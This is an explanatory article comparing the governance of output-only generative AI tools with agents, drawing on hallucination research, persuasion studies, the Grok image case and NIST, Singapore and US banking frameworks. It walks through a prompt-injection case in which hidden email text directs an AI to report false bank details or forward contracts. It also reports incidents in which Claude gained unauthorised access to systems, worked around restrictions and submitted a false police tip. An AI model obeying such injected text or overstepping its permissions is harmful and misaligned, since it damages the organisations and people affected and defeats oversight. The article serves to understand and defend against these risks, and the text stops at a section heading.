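# Governing generative AI tools that produce content but take no actions

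## What is a generative AI tool that takes no actions?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code from patterns learned in large collections of existing material. Many generative AI products are output-only tools, meaning that they return content to a user and cannot themselves change anything in another system. Such a tool can draft an email or write a few lines of code, but a person or another program determines whether the email is sent or the code runs.

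An action is a change that the system itself makes outside the conversation, such as sending a message, editing a file or making a purchase. An agent is an AI system that can choose and carry out such actions in other systems. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts a standard language model, which can draft a letter or recommend a stock, with an agent, which can send the letter and make the trade if it has suitable tools. Governing an output-only tool is therefore mostly about content and the people who handle it: what the tool will produce, what data staff may put into it, who checks the result, and who is responsible for mistakes that get through.

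### From prompt to answer

Every such tool is built around a generative model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses a presidential order's definition of these models as ones that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer.

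The user gives the tool a prompt, which is a request plus any attached documents or pictures. The tool's software usually adds the earlier part of the conversation and text that the user does not see, such as the supplier's standing instructions. Some tools also search a collection of documents and insert the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a stop signal. Newer "reasoning" models generate intermediate working before the answer. Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it step by step towards a picture that fits the prompt. A filter may then block prohibited material, and whatever reaches the user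 is the output.

Nothing in this sequence compares the answer with the world, unless the supplier has added a component for that purpose.

### Why fluent output can be false

Likely text is fluent and often true, because the training material contains many true statements. Facts that follow no pattern are harder for a model to get right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a test from May 2025 in which they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different believable but incorrect title.

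These answers are fabrications, meaning plausible generated content with no basis in fact or source. They are commonly called hallucinations. NIST prefers "confabulation" and also applies the term to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier output in the same exchange. None of the three terms should be read as implying an intention to deceive.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to pre-training, and they show that it would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument compares generating statements with the easier job of sorting them into valid and invalid. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. Use the model as the sorter, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Then, approximately:

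error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, matching how often things occur in the training text. Birthdays fit the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, sorting goes wrong about half the time, so the bound puts the error rate in generation close to 100%. A related result covers facts mentioned exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in it appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always returned "I don't know" would escape the bound, but only by failing to model language.

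Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when that is the honest answer, but often it does not. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human preferences reduced common misconceptions, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that it can also favour answers that merely sound right.

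Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, but it does not eliminate false statements. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of these errors also applies to models that search for documents. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed false statements among the limitations of leading systems.

An error of commission is a mistake that is present in the output. For example, if a meeting agreed on a deadline of 5 May and the generated summary says 15 May, a reviewer can catch the error by checking the recording. This error distorts something in the source, whereas a deadline for a project that nobody discussed would be a fabrication. An error of omission is something important that the output leaves out. If the summary doesn't mention that the finance director objected to the budget, every sentence in it may still be true, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time could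 find nothing wrong.

### Read, change, decide

A model's name does not show whether a tool is output-only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The same model can be used in both a drafting tool and an agent. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, adds that connecting a generative system to a document collection does not by itself make it an agent, because its purpose is still to produce a response. An organisation therefore has to classify the deployed system, including the model and its tools, permissions and settings.

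Official definitions of agents only partly help to identify tools that take no actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the work of an OECD expert group, which defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. Applying that definition depends largely on what "act" means. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts fetching information from a website as an action, and IMDA's examples include searching the web. By that usage, an ordinary chatbot with a search function takes actions.

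A narrower meaning of "action", which counts only changes, is more useful for deciding on controls, because a user can ignore a badly chosen web page but may not be able to recover a deleted file. Stein similarly sorts agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that modify something, and observes that a faulty agent with only analytical tools can deceive its users but cannot act itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action, but presents these terms as its own working vocabulary, not as an established scheme.

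A working test follows from these distinctions. It asks three things about a deployed system:

- What can it read? The answer may be the prompt alone, or it may take in company files, email or the open web. This settles which confidential material could surface in an output and which outside text could influence it.
- What can it change? IMDA separates permission to read from a system from permission to write to it. An output-only tool has no permission to write anywhere outside the conversation.
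- Who decides whether the output is used? It may be the user, a colleague, another program or nobody.

Here is the test applied to four common tools in their simplest form.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change | Who decides whether the output is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without connected tools | The prompt, attachments and the conversation so far | Nothing | The user |
| Image generator | The prompt and any uploaded picture | Nothing | The user, who publishes or discards the picture |
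| Meeting summariser | The recording or transcript, sometimes the calendar entry | Nothing, if it only displays its notes | Whoever circulates the notes |
| Code-suggestion tool | The open file, often other files in the project | Nothing, if it only proposes code | The programmer, who accepts or rejects each suggestion |

The entries for the summariser and the code tool depend on settings. Some organisations will want the summariser to email its notes to everyone who attended. If a fixed rule triggers the email, the system is not an agent, because it has chosen nothing. But it is no longer output-only either, because it has made a change outside the conversation and no person decided that the notes were fit to send. An opinion article, GovCIO Media's *How AI System Behavior Shapes Oversight and Risk*, treats assistants that run on a schedule as ordinary generative tools because an external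 application, not the AI, starts them. That is a fair point about autonomy, but it does not mean that anyone reads the notes before they are sent. The test also applies to two programs together if one automatically acts on the text the other produces.

A code-suggestion tool becomes a coding agent once it can edit files and run commands on its own. Such changes are common enough that a tool's classification can go out of date. Among the publicly available agent tools whose downloads Stein tracked, those that modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

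### Who stands between the output and the person it affects

When a hospital buys a tool for summarising patient records, the software company that offers the tool under its own name is the supplier, which EU law calls the provider. That company may well have built the tool on another company's model. The hospital is the deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. The doctor who asks for a summary is the user. The patient is the person affected, and may never learn that the tool exists.

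NIST uses a nearly identical case to illustrate the danger of fabrication, in which a false summary of patient information could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. But the doctor has the records and can compare the summary with them before treating the patient. If the doctor finds the mistake in time, the patient is not harmed. Any worker who can check a draft before it affects anyone else is in the same position. They may not check it carefully, however, because people tend to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. Evidence is needed to establish how many errors review catches.

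Now suppose that the same hospital puts a chatbot on its public website to answer questions about preparing for a blood test. A patient asks whether to skip breakfast, reads the answer and follows it. The user and the person affected are now the same, and no member of staff sees the answer before the patient acts on it. The patient is also badly placed to notice an error, because they asked about something they did not know. Like the record summariser, this chatbot is an output-only tool, because it changes nothing in any other system. But a professional with the sources to hand decides whether to use the summariser's output, while a member of the public with only the answer decides whether to use the chatbot's.

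GovCIO Media argues that flawed output from generative tools is generally easier to contain than a flawed action, because a reviewer can often stop it before it spreads. The article offers no data for this, and the reasoning fits the doctor's draft far better than the website. It acknowledges as much itself, noting that customer chatbots expose their answers to outsiders without an internal review gate. (Once such a chatbot can also change an appointment or an account, it has begun to act.)

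Suppliers and deployers manage both situations with policies, usage controls and review. Policies are written rules. A supplier's usage policy sets out what customers may do with the tool, and a workplace policy sets out which tools staff may use, for what and with which data. Usage controls are technical and administrative limits that enforce these rules, such as restricted accounts or a block on uploading certain files. Review means checking an output before anyone relies on it. The hospital can require a doctor to review each summary of a patient's record, but it can't review each of the website chatbot's answers without putting an employee into every conversation. It therefore has to do most of its checking earlier, when it tests the chatbot and restricts the subjects it covers, or afterwards, when staff read the logs. By then, the patient may already have followed the advice.

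## How do its risks differ from an agent's?

An agent's actions begin as text, as a chatbot's answers do. To send an email, the agent's model generates a short request naming the mail tool, the recipient and the message, which ordinary software then carries out. An output-only tool would display the same words on a screen, and nothing would happen until somebody used them. Both systems can therefore make the same mistake, and their risks differ mainly in what happens after it.

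### From a bad output to harm

Suppose a model gets a supplier's bank account number wrong. If the number appears in a draft, an employee still has to accept the draft, enter the number in the payment system and approve the payment before the company loses any money. Someone could notice the mistake at each step. An agent with access to the payment system could make the payment within seconds, and the supplier might be the first to notice, when the money doesn't arrive.

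Agents also build on their own mistakes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the system plans, chooses a tool, runs it, updates its record of the situation and repeats until it reaches the goal or gives up. Each pass uses the results of the one before, including any that are wrong. Small error rates therefore add up over a long task. If each step has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This is only an illustration, since real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors. The same arithmetic applies to a person who asks a chatbot 20 questions, but the person can read each answer before asking the next question.

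*From content risk to conduct risk*, a briefing by the law firm Bristows, associates generative AI with content risk, which concerns what a system produces and what its developers trained it on. An output might be inaccurate or misleading, for example, or infringe someone's rights. Agents add conduct risk, which concerns what the system does, how it decides to do it and what happens if it causes harm. After an incident with an agent, the organisation has to explain why the system acted as it did, as well as why it gave a particular answer.

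Bristows gives five reasons why conduct is harder to manage. Errors may be irreversible, decisions may come too fast to supervise, the basis for them may be hard to reconstruct, several agents may interact in unexpected ways, and the same input may lead to different behaviour on different occasions. The last reason also applies to output-only tools. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for one birthday. The other four come from acting, or from taking many steps with no person in between. Bristows bases its argument on how agents work and offers no data on incidents.

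| | Output-only tool whose user reads the output | Agent with permission to make changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Harm waits until someone relies on the output | Harm can follow within seconds |
| Reversibility | The user can discard a bad output, but a decision based on it may be permanent | Staff can restore an edited file from a backup, but cannot take back a file sent to an outsider |
| Number of steps | Usually one answer, then a person | Often many, each building on the last |
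| Access to systems | At most, permission to read | Permission to read and to change or send things |
| Reconstructing events | One prompt and one answer, if someone kept them | A chain of decisions, tool requests and intermediate results, often across several systems |

Reconstructing what an agent did can be very laborious. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which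 Claude reviewed without finding anything else as severe. The circumstances were unusual, because the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet.

An output-only tool leaves a simpler record than an agent does, but the record covers only what happens within the tool. If an employee copies a generated paragraph into a report, the tool's log does not show where the paragraph went or whether anyone checked it.

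### A hidden instruction in an email

The power to act matters even more when someone is trying to cause harm. Prompt injection is text hidden in material an AI system reads that the system follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the supplier's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document all reach the model as one long run of tokens, with no reliable marker of which words carry authority. Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page that the system will read can therefore try to influence it, even without an account on the system. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, cleaning the incoming material and marking it off from the real instructions both help, but neither is reliable yet.

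An email that seems to come from a supplier might contain a question about an unpaid invoice. It might also contain a passage below the question, in white letters on a white background, addressed to any AI system that reads the message.

An employee asks an output-only summariser to summarise an email. If a hidden passage in the email instructs the tool to report that the finance team has approved new bank details for a supplier, the summary may include that claim, giving the employee false information from a source that looks neutral. No money has moved, and the employee can still open the email or ring the finance team. But they may do neither, since people use summaries to avoid reading the original.

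An agent that can search the mailbox and send messages could receive a similar email with hidden instructions to find recent contracts and forward them to an outside address. If the agent complies, the files leave the company during a routine request, and deleting the sent message doesn't bring them back. The employee may see only an accurate summary of the invoice query.

Bristows draws the same contrast between a flawed output, which a person can reject, and an action on the organisation's behalf. It adds that an attacker does not need to break into anything, because the agent already has the authority the attacker wants to misuse. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* is broader and more pessimistic, finding that new capabilities and new openings for attackers have repeatedly outpaced defences as systems move from producing content to taking action.

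Reading outside material exposes a system to injection, and the system's permissions limit what an injection can do. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey excludes simple question-answering tools only if they take in no outside content, so the exclusion doesn't cover an email summariser. The summariser must also be output-only in practice. For example, if the chat window automatically loads pictures from web addresses in an answer, an address containing confidential text could send that text outside the organisation without anyone clicking on it.

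### A false tip to the police

Agents can also do things that nobody, including an attacker, intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal impact.

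The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, in an automated test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. It reached a page about an unsolved murder that included a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, including the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of the killer.

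Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them almost twelve weeks after the event, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

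An output-only tool could have drafted the same tip but not submitted it. A person would have had to paste invented evidence into a police form, and a tester who only wanted an example task would have had no reason to do that. Withholding permission to submit is also a stronger safeguard than the instructions were, because it does not depend on a complete list of prohibitions, and Anthropic's list had a gap.

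Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The police tip looks different in the published account, because the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Training a model to respect restrictions would not necessarily prevent a case like this.

### Persuasion needs no further action

An output-only tool is not necessarily low-risk. In the cases above, harm comes from using an output, and whoever uses it has a chance to reject it first. But persuasion takes effect when someone reads the output.

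*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

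The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did.

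The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Relying on readers to catch false statements therefore looks like an especially weak safeguard when the tool is arguing a case.

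In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system had no access to the money, but conversations with it raised the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects had faded considerably when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

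Those participants had signed up for paid studies and spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a policy. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may never bring up policy, although the supplier could try to make the chatbot do so. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler attempt would work.

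The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

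Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Velez and colleagues added a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics to give the chatbot more openings, yet it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the modified chatbot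 as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The experiment covered a single policy on which few people have firm views, and the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained. A supplier that pushed harder might have a larger effect, but would be easier to detect.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world. The two sets of experiments suggest this is partly because a persuasive conversation has to happen first. The power to act does matter here, because a chatbot has to wait for a user, whereas a system that can send messages can start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange texts with voters.

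### Help with laboratory work

A chatbot might also give a malicious person knowledge or skills they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models helped people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked without guidance on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help without that screening.

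Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and with so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a real effect. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, but they apply only to models from mid-2025, and suppliers have released much stronger ones since.

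Preventing a tool from taking actions does little to reduce this risk. The work was physical, so an agent with access to email and files could not have done it either, and the user would take any harmful step. Suppliers have to intervene earlier, by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by screening what users ask for.

### Abusive images and the Grok case

An abusive image can harm the person it depicts even if the system that made it does nothing else. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total covers all sexualised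 images, whether or not the subject consented.

Grok published many of the pictures automatically. A user could reply to someone's photograph on X, tag Grok and describe the change, and Grok's account would post the result in the same public thread without anyone having to approve it first. Used this way, Grok was not an output-only tool, because it changed what appeared on a public website. In Grok's separate app, the user received the picture and decided whether to publish it.

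On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation through these replies to paying subscribers, but people could still make images in the separate app. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the UK regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

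Turning off automatic posting would have slowed the spread of the pictures and spared some people from finding them under their own posts. But anyone could still have made a picture in the app and posted it by hand, or used it to threaten the person it showed. Requiring users to review each picture would have achieved little, because they had asked for the picture themselves.

### What changes without the power to act

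Risks that depend on the system's own permissions shrink the most. An output-only tool cannot forward files, make payments, submit forms or delete records, whether by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. This protection doesn't rely on anyone paying attention, as long as the tool really has no way to make changes.

Output-only tools can still expose data. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, whatever staff type or upload goes to the supplier. A tool that searches company files can also show an employee a document they should not see, and the employee can send it to an outsider even though the tool cannot. Output-only tools can still produce harmful content, and they can still persuade people once a conversation has begun.

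An output-only tool can produce fabrications, omissions, misleading summaries and faulty code, but these do no harm until someone relies on them. With these errors, the tool is therefore safer than an agent only to the extent that people check its output well. A hospital doctor with the records to hand is well placed to do this, but a patient reading the hospital's website is not.

Checking also requires someone who wants the output to be right. A lawyer reviewing a contract summary does, but a user who asked for a sexual image of a colleague does not. Someone in a persuasive conversation may want the truth but be unable to tell which claims are false. In the last two cases, having a person decide what happens next does not help, so the supplier, the platform or the law has to provide the control.

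## How do official frameworks treat tools and agents, and when does a tool cross over?

Governments wrote their first guidance on generative AI when most products only returned content, and added guidance on agents later. An organisation that uses both kinds of system has to work out which guidance applies to each, and notice when a system changes from one kind to the other.

### NIST's twelve risks

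NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. Both are voluntary. The Profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Seven mainly concern what the output contains: fabrications, help with weapons of mass destruction, violent or hateful material, obscene or abusive images, bias, misleading information, and copied work or trade secrets. The other five are loss of privacy, weaker computer security, environmental costs, untraceable third-party components, and unhealthy ways of relating to AI systems, including automation bias.

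An agent paying the wrong supplier doesn't fit neatly into any of the risk categories on NIST's list. NIST included only risks that already had evidence behind them in 2024 and left out speculative risks that more advanced systems might pose.

NIST's profile also contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to LatticeFlow AI's *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile*. NIST sorts them under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They concentrate on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and provenance (tracking where content came from). That focus still suits output-only tools.

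NIST is now revising the parent framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on the web version, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction concerns the parent framework, but the Profile's entries on misleading information, environmental impacts and bias address similar topics, so they may also change.

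NIST's work on agents has come out separately. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported the start of a standards programme in February. ExecutiveGov lists the programme's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. Schlenoff noted in a keynote for a 2026 standards summit that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

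Identity matters because an organisation can't limit or trace what an agent does if the agent works under an employee's login. In August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and in October Booth (2026) published design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions without being instructed to. (Following a recent executive order, US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots.) In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents for comment until 18 December.

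### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore has separate frameworks for tools and agents. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers models that generate text, images and other media. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, it has nine dimensions, the first of which is accountability.

The framework for agents followed in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), justifies a separate document by pointing to agents' ability to change their environment. The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing users.

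The framework from Singapore's IMDA treats agents as software built on language models, so they inherit the familiar problems of fabrication, bias, data leaks and prompt injection. The existing controls for those problems still apply, in addition to the new ones for agents.

| Area | Carried over from generative AI | Added for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The organisation answers for how it uses the system | Each agent has its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent |
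| Access | Protection of confidential data | The fewest tools and permissions the task needs, and never more than the authorising person has |
| Testing | Accuracy and safety of outputs on representative examples | Whether the agent uses the right tools, in the right order, and asks for approval when it should |
| Human checks | Someone reviews the content | Someone approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions before they happen |
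| Monitoring | Records of use and reports of problems | Records of every step, with alerts and a way to stop the agent |
| Users | Training on limits and common errors | Information on what the agent may do, and whom to contact if it malfunctions |

IMDA prefers limits built into the software to limits written into the agent's instructions. Written instructions can have gaps, as Anthropic's did in the case of the police tip. An output-only tool is the extreme case of building limits into the software.

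IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It added a system's complexity and its dependence on outside suppliers to the factors that raise risk. It also added advice on managing changes and on detecting approvers who have stopped paying attention.

The two frameworks overlap more than one would expect from their titles. One of IMDA's examples for agents is a system at Bank of Singapore that reads customers' tax submissions, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff check the memo and make every decision. As IMDA describes it, the system only produces a draft, so judged by its permissions it is close to an output-only tool, even though several agents work inside it. IMDA separates what a system can do from how freely it decides how to do it, so a system may plan its own reading in an elaborate way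 and still have no power to change anything.

### What the US banking agencies left out

Banks have long had to manage model risk, the risk of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the version for national banks is *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

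The new guidance excludes both generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers neither a chatbot that drafts letters nor an agent that moves money.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a sign that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argues that banks must still confront its risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have tools they can use.

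Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The agencies may therefore have stepped back from the systems that most need attention.

Stanley is right about the banks' duty. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, so excluding chatbots and agents from it can't exempt a bank from anything. But the guidance describes how to test, validate and monitor a model, and the exclusion leaves banks with no equivalent description for a chatbot or an agent.

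The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but they do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine examinations. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September.

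On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) explains that the April principles apply to other kinds of AI, and that the new document is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and expects banks to identify, measure, monitor and control AI's contribution to the risks they already manage. However, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

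The OCC suggests ranking uses of AI by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the deciding and doing the bank hands over), rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance would probably not cover that simple agent even without the exclusion for AI, because its definition of a model leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

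### How a tool crosses over

An organisation may approve a tool because it takes no actions, and find a year later that it now does. This can happen in four ways, only some of which involve a decision by anyone in charge.

**The supplier adds a feature.** A writing assistant that the company bought for drafting may gain a button that sends the draft or updates a customer's record, even though the company has bought nothing new and the product's name and price haven't changed. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD prepares for this by confining agents built into a supplier's product to that product by default, so they can't act freely across MSD's other systems. This contains most of the damage, but an agent inside a customer database could still alter the database. A contract that requires the supplier to announce such features and leave them off until the customer enables them would address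 the risk from new features more directly.

**Staff add connectors one by one, and connectors that look harmless individually can be dangerous together.** A connector links the AI system to another program, such as a calendar or a document store. If one connector reads confidential contracts and another posts to an outside website, an instruction hidden in material the system reads could make it publish the contracts. Neither connector could leak them by itself. Five connectors make ten possible pairs, and a company that only assesses each connector separately leaves all ten unexamined. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted material could travel through the whole system, a method called taint tracing.

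When GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, it barred the agents from connecting to outside tools through the usual protocol. It later began allowing connections to approved services, starting with the design program Figma.

**Another program starts using the output.** Suppose a tool labels complaints "urgent" or "routine", and a clerk decides what to do with each one. A colleague writes a script that sends a standard reply to every routine complaint and closes it. If the tool wrongly labels a complaint "routine", it is now closed without anyone reading it. Inspecting the tool would not reveal this change, because its permissions and settings page are the same as before, so the organisation also needs a record of what uses the tool's outputs.

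**A person may still click "approve" without reading.** IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may only mean that the proposals are good. Response times are better evidence. At 240 words a minute, reading a 160-word email takes 40 seconds. If the typical approval takes three seconds, most approvers are not reading the emails.

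A single approval can also cover many later actions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, asks before it edits files, and that permission expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a command can last permanently for a project. This spares programmers interruptions, but the permission may still be in force after the project gains access to customers' data. Tencent partly addresses this by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the programmer has approved similar ones. GovTech let its programmers run agents in a closed-off environment where some commands need no approval, which leaves them fewer requests to review.

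### One email assistant, four settings

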